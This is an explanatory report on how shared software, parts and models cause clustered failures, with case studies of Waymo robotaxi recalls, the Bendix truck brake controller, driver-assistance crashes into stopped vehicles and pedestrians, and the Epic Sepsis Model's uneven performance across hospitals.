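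If both dates are right, there were two groups of three, four days apart, and the Burlingame cars are among the recall's first eight incidents. The press accounts of the recall do not give locations for the three events of 9 November, so there is no good evidence that those cars were at one site.

The evidence for Burlingame is better but still mixed. The Associated Press and CBS News both describe one incident at one closure. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the three cars entered on separate occasions, which could mean different nights or just different minutes.

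Seven failures at one closure would suggest that something unusual about it confused the software in car after car. Failures at seven different closures would suggest that ordinary roadwork is enough to trigger the fault, which would be more worrying for the fleet because ordinary closures are much more common than unusual ones.

Even a confirmed single site would not prove that each car made its own mistake. In April 2024, six Waymo cars got stuck at a closed on-ramp to Highway 101 in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reported Waymo's explanation that one car had pulled over in an area blocked by cones and other vehicles had followed it in. Some of those vehicles had human drivers, who made the same error without Waymo's software, so the software may not have been the main reason for the cluster. If the cars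 of 18 May were driving close together, some of them may also have followed the one in front.

### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing its driverless cars on California freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The order also cited a Waymo car on Interstate 280 that tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

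The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Until then, Waymo can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, and its driverless cars still use ordinary streets.

Waymo also suspended driverless freeway service outside California, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The incidents the DMV cited all happened in the Bay Area, but cars elsewhere relied on the same driving system. The suspension was a sensible precaution, but it meant that freeway service stopped in every Waymo city at about the same time, even though no car had crashed in a closed lane. An estimate of losses from a shared fault that counted only collisions would leave out this loss of service.

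According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), this was the second time Waymo had paused freeway operations, after May. The June recall report also describes earlier restrictions, which followed the Phoenix incidents in April. In both April and May, Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and resumed, and its cars later drove into roadwork again.

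### How a fleet-wide fix can leave a fault everywhere

Over-the-air updates let Waymo change its whole fleet quickly. It updated the software in all 672 cars within two weeks of the utility-pole collision, and it applied its flood restrictions to all 3,791 cars on the day of the incident. But an incomplete fix also reaches every car. An update can also introduce a new fault across the fleet, which is how the school-bus problem began.

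Waymo's cars had long had features meant to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing it, and the older features then made the car drive on too early. Those features had not caused this behaviour before, so the fault seems to have come from combining them with the new predictions. Waymo had broadly deployed the release by mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September, according to the company's report to NHTSA.

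Waymo sent a correction to all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The cause is established for the 12 citations that Waymo attributed to the fault. But by 5 December, school officials in Austin and Atlanta knew of a combined 26 incidents, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The same fault may have caused some of these without leading to a citation.

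Others probably had a different cause. The six Atlanta incidents date back to May, months before the August release, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo's engineers also found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, so some cars were probably already doing this before the increase.

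Austin officials counted at least five more incidents after Waymo told them it had updated the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times, which would have kept the cars away from most school buses whatever was causing the incidents. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had complied or planned to.

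One later incident clearly had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The November update could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and a person then gave it the wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers make this mistake too.

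In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the recall's fix was adequate. The agency noted that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

This is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas almost a year had passed since the fix. More incidents could easily occur in the longer period even if each car passed stopped school buses much less often. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after it, and which of the later incidents involved the original fault. The query is meant to identify the causes of the later incidents.

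The freeway remedy had a similar history. By 29 June 2026, Waymo had sent every car capable of driverless operation new software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Driverless freeway service began to resume on 25 June. The closed-lane incidents described in the November recall began on 1 October.

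The DMV pointed out that the November incidents came after these corrective actions. The remedy therefore did not solve the whole problem, but a different error may have caused the later incidents. Waymo filed a separate recall for the closed lanes and attributed the events to unusual circumstances. The June update addressed the two possible causes named in the earlier recall, so any third cause would have remained in every car.

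Waymo first responded to the flooding fault by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. The software's response to floodwater stayed the same in all 3,791 cars, so the protection depended on predicting where the water would be. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were entering flooded streets. Flooded streets also caused the November pause in San Francisco. The recall concerned higher-speed roads, so the cars involved in these pauses may not all have had the same problem.

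A gradual rollout can provide some evidence about whether a fix works, because some cars have it before others. The gates-and-chains update took from 7 November to 26 December 2024 to reach the whole fleet, and a Waymo car hit a barrier on 11 December. The collision would show that the fix was incomplete if that car already had the new software, but would not be evidence against the fix if it still had the old version. The recall report does not identify which version the car was running. It states that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but does not claim that the fault was eliminated.

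### What Waymo's safety record leaves out

Waymo said the closed-lane events involved no collisions or injuries, and that its cars outperform comparable human benchmarks and greatly reduce injury-causing crashes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On school buses, it said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

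The school-bus claim is encouraging because, if the incidents did stop in March, one of Waymo's later changes may have fixed what the recall remedy did not. But a lack of citations doesn't show that there were no incidents. The first known case of the recalled fault did not lead to a citation, and Waymo found it only through its own monitoring. Schools were also closed for part of the period.

There is good evidence for Waymo's wider claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. In late 2025 the company reported 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim. The Los Angeles Times analyzed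 federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

However, a crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven, so it doesn't show when or where the crashes happened. Two fleets could each drive 100 million miles in a year and have 50 injury crashes. In the first fleet, the crashes might happen on 50 different days. In the second, 30 might be spread over the year and 20 might happen in one city on one stormy evening. Both fleets would have a rate of 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. If human drivers had a rate of 2.5, both operators could truthfully claim a rate 80 percent lower, but only the second fleet's crashes would have led to 20 calls to the same ambulance service in one evening.

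An injury-crash rate also leaves out incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as the 11 closed-lane events. These events are still useful warnings about the software, because whether a car hits anyone in a closed lane depends partly on where the road crew happens to be standing.

The average accident rate per mile can fall while the potential for a large cluster of failures grows. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times, though the rate per mile was falling. In a larger fleet, more cars receive each new software fault, and more of them are likely to encounter a given lane closure or flooded street.

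The average is probably the most useful figure for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver. A fire chief or an insurer preparing for many cars to fail at once would also want to know the largest number that have failed from one cause within a few hours, and how many handled the same trigger safely. Waymo's recall reports sometimes allow a rough estimate of the first number, as with the seven cars on 18 May, but they do not give the second.

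## Do different carmakers' driving systems fail together because they share parts or design rules?

Waymo writes its own driving software and runs it in its own cars. Most carmakers, by contrast, buy much of their driver-assistance technology from suppliers. This technology includes automatic emergency braking, which brakes if the driver doesn't respond to a hazard, and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead. One supplier may sell the same camera, chip, radar or perception software to many competing brands, so a fault in one of these parts could affect cars from otherwise unrelated makers.

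Many carmakers share a supplier, the Israeli company Mobileye, which makes chips and software for interpreting camera images. At the end of 2024 it was working with more than 50 carmakers, and its products were in about 1,200 vehicle models and 200 million vehicles, according to MarkLines. It shipped another 35.6 million EyeQ chips in 2025, according to MarketBeat. In its results for that year, Mobileye reported repeat driver-assistance orders from all ten of its largest customers.

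Mobileye sells its chips mainly to "Tier 1" suppliers, which build finished units, such as windscreen cameras, and deliver them to carmakers. The carmaker decides how the car should act on what the unit detects, including how high the detection confidence must be before the car brakes. Two brands with the same camera may therefore respond differently to the same scene. If engineers at both brands choose the same rule, their cars may fail together even when the cameras differ.

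Those 200 million vehicles run several generations of Mobileye chips and software, so they do not all use the same model. Mobileye's newer products have more in common. The company told investors that its four advanced products, from driver assistance to robotaxis, share a chip, map data, validation infrastructure and large parts of their perception and decision-making software. Shared validation could matter as much as shared code, since a test that misses a fault in one product may miss it in the others. Two customers alone expect to put the chip and a full set of Mobileye software into 19 million vehicles, according to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Reports Fiscal 2025 Revenue of $1.894 Billion*.

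### A brake controller in five truck brands

The best-documented failure of a shared part across manufacturers involves conventional software in heavy trucks, not a learned model. The supplier Bendix makes the EC80, an electronic controller for antilock brakes. One of its minor functions is to receive a signal from the trailer over the truck's power line and light a warning lamp in the cab.

If the power line has a lot of electrical noise and the trailer's signal is weak, the EC80 brake controller may process the signal incorrectly and stop working. This can disable the antilock brakes, traction control and stability control. Cruise control and collision mitigation may fail too, because they depend on the controller. In extremely rare cases, the truck may respond incorrectly to an automatic braking request before the controller shuts down. Bendix described these failures in NHTSA's *Part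 573 Safety Recall Report 25E073* (2025), which extended an earlier recall.

The trigger is more likely to occur in trucks that pull more than one trailer, and devices such as trailer trackers can weaken the signal further. A truck with a strong signal and little electrical noise on its power line may never show the fault.

Bendix first reported the defect in October 2024, in a recall of 442,139 controllers, according to NHTSA (2024). Bendix had supplied these to Volvo Trucks and Navistar, which makes International trucks. In November it added a third manufacturer, Paccar, which raised the total to 744,246 (Justia, *BENDIX EC80 ECU 9999*, 2024). Volvo Group recalled more than 187,000 Volvo and Mack trucks, according to Trucking Dive, and Paccar recalled about 221,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth vehicles, according to AutoInformed.

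By early December Paccar had received 2,505 warranty claims but no reports of crashes or injuries, according to Land Line. That is about one claim for every 88 recalled vehicles. As with Waymo's software recalls, the fault was present in every vehicle but showed up in far fewer.

The remedy was new software without the defective function. A year later, Bendix found that some part numbers it had thought obsolete were still active in its internal systems. It had sold about 2,300 more controllers with the same or very similar software, mostly as replacement parts, and had to recall those too.

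The cause is established, because Bendix identified the faulty function and admitted the fault in a formal filing. The same failure happened in different trucks at different times, because each truck failed only under its own combination of noise and weak signal. But the case shows that one supplier's fault can affect at least five competing brands, and that seemingly separate safety functions can fail together when one controller fails.

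No comparable recall appears to trace failures at several carmakers to one supplier's learned perception model. A General Motors recall is closer in subject, but it involved only one carmaker's vehicles. The front camera module in some 2023 Chevrolet Colorado and GMC Canyon pickups could falsely detect an obstacle and make the vehicle brake, according to Fleet Maintenance's *NHTSA issues recalls for emergency brakes, battery fires* (2024).

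### Different braking systems in the same trucks

Another truck investigation gives a rare comparison between braking systems. In October 2025, NHTSA stepped up an inquiry into Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks that reportedly braked for nonexistent obstacles. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 trucks and 347 reports, 24 of them involving a crash. The manufacturer, Daimler Trucks, said most false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by five miles per hour.

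Daimler offered three versions of the Detroit Assurance system and a fourth system, Wabco OnGuard. NHTSA found that the three Detroit Assurance versions failed at similar rates, while trucks of the same models and years with OnGuard had a significantly lower rate of claims. If the roads alone explained the failures, all four systems should have had similar rates.

The comparison suggests that the cause is within the Detroit Assurance systems, though it doesn't identify the part or rule the three versions share. Companies with OnGuard trucks may also drive different routes or report fewer problems. The comparison is still stronger evidence than a list of similar incidents, because it looks at the same truck model with different braking systems.

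### Crashes into stopped vehicles

No such comparison exists for crashes into stopped vehicles, which have involved partial automation systems from more than one carmaker. These systems steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary police cars, fire engines and other emergency vehicles. By June 2022 the agency had found 16 such crashes and 15 injuries, and the investigation covered about 830,000 cars, according to IoT World Today's *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla's Autopilot* (2022). Fortune (2022) reported that emergency braking had at least slowed the car in about half the cases. In the crashes with video, the driver should have been able to see the emergency vehicle for an average of eight seconds before impact.

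The investigation grew to include other kinds of crash. NHTSA analysed 211, in which 14 people died. For 109 of them, it could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. In 59, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it, and in 19 of those more than ten. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings had sometimes been insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. By then, Tesla had recalled every car with Autopilot for that reason.

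The two best-documented Ford crashes happened in early 2024, and both involved Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how one hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, the other hit a stationary Hyundai at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit and pushed it into a stopped Toyota, killing the Hyundai and Toyota drivers. Investigators found no record that either Mach-E or its driver braked or steered before the crash.

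The Philadelphia car recorded more about what its sensors detected. The camera system did not identify a threat. The system that combines camera and radar data detected the Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 42 feet away, but its confidence in the detection was too low to request emergency braking. NTSB calculated that even at 62 mph, a car would need to start braking at least 146 feet away to stop in time, assuming a deceleration of 1 *g* (the acceleration due to gravity).

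### Why a car may ignore a stationary object

Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, and both cars were exceeding that speed. Ford defined a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors had never recognised as moving. Emergency braking had no such speed cutoff for vehicles, but it required high confidence from the combined camera and radar data.

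Ford said it chose the 65 mph limit to avoid false alarms. Radar measures the speed of moving vehicles well, but signs, bridges and overpasses also reflect its signal and may look like stopped cars. At higher speeds the car has to identify objects from farther away, where mistakes are more likely. Sudden braking on a clear highway can also cause a crash.

An example with invented numbers shows why false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose a car passes one sign or bridge per mile and encounters a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 100,000 miles. If its software mistakes one in 10,000 signs and bridges for a stopped vehicle, it will brake for ten of them in those 100,000 miles. Even if it detects the one real vehicle, ten of its eleven stops will be false alarms.

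Engineers can require the system to be more confident before it brakes, but it may then brake too late for a real vehicle, or not at all. Moving vehicles are easier to identify because signs and bridges don't move, so a system might respond well to a slow truck but badly to a parked one.

Drivers do complain about false alarms. Tesla owners reported that their cars braked suddenly at higher speeds with nothing in their lane. NHTSA closed an inquiry into these reports after finding that the demonstrated hazard was low, but it did not rule out a defect.

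### A part, a rule, the driver or the scene?

There is little evidence that Tesla's and Ford's crashes came from a part that both companies used. NHTSA did not blame one in its conclusions about Autopilot, and NTSB did not include one in its probable causes for the Ford crashes.

A shared design rule is more plausible. Ford told NTSB that its approach to false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry, and that it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to have enough confidence to brake in such conditions. Ford has an interest in presenting its limits as normal, but documents from Bendix, a supplier, give its claim some support. Bendix warns users that its truck collision system performs less well at large speed differences and in low light, and that radar may miss targets or detect false ones. This is evidence of a common sensing problem, but it doesn't show that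 other companies adopted Ford's 65 mph cutoff. NHTSA has not published a corresponding rule for Autopilot.

Common test standards may also have encouraged carmakers to build systems with similar limits. When Ford built these Mach-Es, the US government's crash-rating programme tested emergency braking for a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph, and the European equivalent tested it at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in these tests, but the results were weak evidence of how it would perform at 70 mph.

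The evidence is strongest for driver inattention, which Tesla and Ford tried to prevent in different ways. Tesla checked for hands on the steering wheel, but Fortune reported that many drivers had their hands on the wheel and still failed to act. Ford used a camera to track the driver's gaze. In San Antonio, the driver could keep looking at the navigation screen because a brief glance at the road reset the warning timer. In Philadelphia, the driver, who had also been drinking, was probably holding a phone in front of the windshield, so the system classified her as watching the road.

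Each company monitored a substitute for attention that drivers could satisfy without paying attention. Some of the problem was particular to Tesla, however. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted a driver's steering more than competing systems did, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, according to Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be*.

Both Ford crashes also happened in difficult conditions, at night and at highway speed, just after a car ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicle. NTSB concluded that these conditions were probably beyond what the Fords' collision-avoidance systems could handle. Still, both cars ahead avoided the stopped vehicles, although one then lost control and hit a barrier.

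A new federal standard also suggests that the limit is not permanent. From September 2029, most new US cars will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least begin to brake at speeds up to about 90 mph.

Inattention is therefore an established common factor, and it is reasonable to infer that several manufacturers' systems share a sensing limit. Ford's system has a rule for ignoring stationary objects at high speed, but it is only suspected that other manufacturers' systems do too. Crash counts can't settle the matter because manufacturers learn of crashes in different ways. Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the US total, but its cars send crash data automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum.

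### Reflective clothing

Experiments can test different brands in the same scene, so researchers no longer have to guess how difficult the scene was. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) did this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They drove 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road in the dark.

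The mannequin wore black clothes, black clothes with a reflective jacket, black clothes with reflective strips, or white clothes. The strips were arranged to make a person's movement easier to recognise. The researchers tested each outfit under three levels of road lighting with the car's low beams on. They also tested the black outfit with high beams and no road lighting.

The Honda hit the mannequin in 84 percent of trials and the Mazda in 88 percent. The Subaru hit it in 2 percent and stopped completely in all but one trial. When the mannequin wore black clothing on an unlit road, the Honda did not slow down with low beams, while the Mazda reduced its speed by 30 percent. With high beams, the Honda reduced its speed by 40 percent and the Mazda by 68 percent. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the reflective strips, which are meant to make people safer.

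This is good evidence about real cars because the researchers tested complete production vehicles, including their sensors and software. Honda and Mazda are competing brands, yet their cars failed in the same condition. The Subaru succeeded, so technology already on sale could handle the scene, and the failures must be partly due to something about the Honda and the Mazda.

These failures don't show that the two cars shared a faulty part. When two systems fail this often, most of their failures will coincide whatever the cause. If their failures were independent, both would hit the mannequin in about 74 percent of matched trials (0.84 × 0.88). At those failure rates, the overlap can only range from 72 to 84 percent, so even an exact count of joint failures would be weak evidence for or against a common cause. The results with reflective strips are more informative than the totals, because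 both cars failed to respond to the same unusual appearance.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate or the detection algorithms too brittle. They do not identify a supplier or training dataset that the two cars share. The study tested only three models at one approach speed, so it can't show how common the problem is across the market.

The Honda's result also shows that a standard test can miss a weakness. IIHS had previously rated the CR-V "advanced" for avoiding pedestrians at night and the Forester "superior", the higher rating, according to Carrier Management (2025). The dummies in that test wore black shirts and blue trousers. In real traffic, pedestrian braking reduces crashes by 27 percent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*.

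### Emergency lights

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, looked for a technical explanation for Tesla's crashes into emergency vehicles. The researchers used the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems to record a car with flashing emergency lights on its roof. Two of the systems were built into cars, one of them a Tesla Model 3, and the other five were simpler products such as dashboard cameras.

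The researchers ran the videos through four openly available object detectors: YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a driving system ignores objects that score below a chosen threshold. In the Tesla video, confidence stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. With the lights on, it repeatedly fell below 0.4 in three of the detectors. SSD's score for the same car was 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in another with them on.

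In video from another of the cameras, the detectors' confidence scores rose and fell about 1.3 times per second. In a separate laboratory test, a light sensor measured the same frequency in the brightness of emergency lights, which supports the explanation that glare was causing the errors. The effect was strongest in the dark. Tracking software, which follows an object from one frame to the next, did not make up for the missed detections.

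The pattern of the lights also affected detection. The researchers tried 14 patterns from two sets of lights. Faster R-CNN still detected the car with at least 0.9 confidence in about 90 percent of frames with blue lights, but its confidence fell below 0.4 in about a fifth of frames with red and blue lights.

Feldman and colleagues take the similar results from all four detectors as a sign of a systemic problem. But all four had learned from the same public image collection, COCO, so their common weakness could come from those images, from the glare itself or from both. Bommasani and colleagues found that shared training data makes failures coincide more, which makes the images a plausible cause.

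The study also found a data gap that separate developers could easily share. The researchers could find no comprehensive dataset of emergency vehicles with their lights on at night, so they added artificial lights to existing night images. They then built a system that combined a detector retrained on such images with software for removing glare. The system raised average confidence by 0.20 for two of the detectors.

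None of this shows how a Tesla detects emergency vehicles, because the researchers used Tesla's camera but not its detection software. They say their findings may differ from the actual causes of the crashes. NHTSA told Feldman and colleagues that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had responded inappropriately to flashing emergency lights, but it didn't name the systems or say whether they had a common supplier. Emergency lights can't explain the Ford crashes, since neither car hit an emergency vehicle.

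### How the evidence compares with a single fleet

The Bendix recall shows that evidence for a shared failure across brands can be as strong as evidence from a single fleet. Its explanation of the fault is more precise than those in some of Waymo's filings. But the fault was an ordinary software error, which Bendix could find by inspecting one function. For learned perception models, the evidence across brands is much weaker than the evidence from Waymo's fleet, where the company knows which software each car runs and has admitted that the software contributed to specific failures.

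The reflective-strip result is the best reason to suspect that cars from different makers share a weakness in perception. Researchers could test this by repeating the trials with several brands that use the same supplier's camera and several that don't. If only the brands with the same camera failed, the camera or its software would be the likely cause. If nearly all the brands failed, a common sensing limit or similar training data would be a better explanation. Crash records are a poor substitute for these trials because they seldom identify the supplier of a car's perception system.

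## What happened when hundreds of hospitals ran the same sepsis model?

Hundreds of US hospitals have run the Epic Sepsis Model inside the same health-record software, so we know they shared a model, whereas it is often unclear whether cars of different makes that fail in the same way share a part. Researchers at several of these hospitals have tested the model on their own patients, so much of the evidence comes from outside the company that sells it.

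Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, and clinicians often can't tell at the time whether a patient has sepsis. Software that checks every patient's record around the clock might detect it sooner.

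Epic Systems supplies electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. It released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 as part of that software.

### How the score works

The first version is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Every hospital with this version had the same weights. The penalty keeps the weights small during training, which makes the model less likely to learn chance patterns. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

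Epic considered hundreds of possible inputs and kept about 50. They include lab results, vital signs, medication orders, other illnesses and earlier hospital visits, as Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

The model produces a score from 0 to 100 that estimates the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score at or above it triggers an alert. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, used a threshold of 6 for its inpatients, and many other institutions used 5 or 6, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

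With a threshold that low, a single input can trigger an alert. Suppose a patient's other data put the risk at 2 percent, and an antibiotic order has a weight of 1.2 (an invented figure). Logistic regression adds that weight to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of sepsis divided by the chance of no sepsis. This raises the risk from 2 to 6.3 percent. The doctor who ordered the antibiotics would then get an alert about an infection they already suspected.

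Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the model produces an alert. Positive predictive value is the share of patients with alerts who turn out to have sepsis. Both depend on the score threshold for alerts. The area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

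### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33 percent and its positive predictive value was 12 percent.

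For every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 181 patients, 22 of whom had sepsis, and missed the other 44 patients with sepsis. Picking 181 patients at random would have found about 12 with sepsis. Of the 22 patients the model found, only about five had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors. An alert could have helped these patients most, and there was one of them for every 38 alerts.

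Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the wards. It also said hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Epic argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients in the study whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

The model's alerts could have helped the 183 patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more patients with sepsis, and the AUC would still have been 0.63. Epic's point about thresholds therefore explains some of the alert burden but not the gap between the two AUCs.

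### The COVID-19 alert surge

The pandemic changed the mix of patients in many hospitals within a few weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) examined how this affected the model by counting its alerts in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They aligned the records by each hospital's first COVID-19 case and used an alert threshold of 6, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

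From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9 to 21 percent, and two weeks later it was 23 percent.

This happened partly because hospitals had postponed elective surgery, so many of their healthier patients were gone. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come from 14 percent of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, from the way the model scored COVID-19, or from both.

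Michigan Medicine paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. Epic had built the model before COVID-19. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan physician who worked on both studies, suggested that the excess alerts might be due to dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives.

The pandemic reached all 24 hospitals, and they all ran the model with the same weights, but its effect on alerts was uneven. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, while results varied more among smaller ones.

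Good evidence shows that alerts surged, but a drop in the model's accuracy is only suspected. The study did not measure accuracy, and the alerts may often have been correct, since more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. The study also did not include hospitals with a different warning tool, which might have produced more alerts in those weeks too.

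Even correct alerts can be a problem if staff have no time to respond. As with Waymo's remote-assistance team during the San Francisco blackout, demand for attention rose in many places for the same reason, when staff were already busy. The usual response to a sepsis alert may also have been wrong for these patients, because many hospitals had designed their procedures for bacterial infections.

### Why the same model did better in some hospitals

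The same sepsis model can perform worse at some hospitals than at others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The first version of the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

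An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in the model. Suppose the model scores a patient with sepsis above a fairly healthy patient 95 percent of the time, but above a seriously ill patient without sepsis only 60 percent of the time. If half of a hospital's patients without sepsis are seriously ill, the AUC is about 0.78. If 80 percent of them are, it is 0.67. A cancer centre could therefore get much worse results than a community hospital with the same model.

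Published AUCs for the model's first version range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. This range exaggerates the differences between hospitals, because researchers tested the model in different ways. The lowest figure is based only on predictions made before treatment began, while the study with the highest used diagnosis codes to decide who had sepsis.

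Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* by applying the same definition of sepsis at four health systems. The AUC of the model's first version still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

This variation makes it hard to say how many hospitals the model failed, because published tests cover only a few of the hundreds that had it. Applying Michigan's results to the rest would probably overstate the problem at hospitals with healthier patients.

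### What the hospitals had in common

One proposed cause is the definition of sepsis that Epic used in training. Singh explained that Epic identified cases from billing codes, although billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when.

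Singh and his colleagues used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They also excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Singh said these changes explained why the AUC fell from Epic's figures to 0.63, and that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms. But a score that rises only after doctors have acted is of little use to a hospital that wants an early warning.

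The inputs may have had a similar flaw, because orders for medicines and tests partly record what the doctor already suspects. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of this idea on 77,000 adults, nearly 5 percent of whom had sepsis. Across the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 percent of the time. This fell to 62 percent for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent, little better than chance, for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

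Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who worked on the study, said her team suspected that some of the data reflected which patients clinicians already thought had sepsis. The fall in accuracy supports this but doesn't prove it. Patients may show fewer signs of sepsis before doctors suspect it, which would make them harder for any tool to identify.

A lack of local testing probably allowed the model's weakness to last longer, though it didn't cause it. According to the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them on their own patients. Hospitals that rely on the vendor's accuracy figures are relying on the same test as well as the same model. Local tests could have led some hospitals to change their thresholds or leave the alerts off. Epic itself advised hospitals to tune the model before use, which suggests it didn't think one setting would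 suit every hospital.

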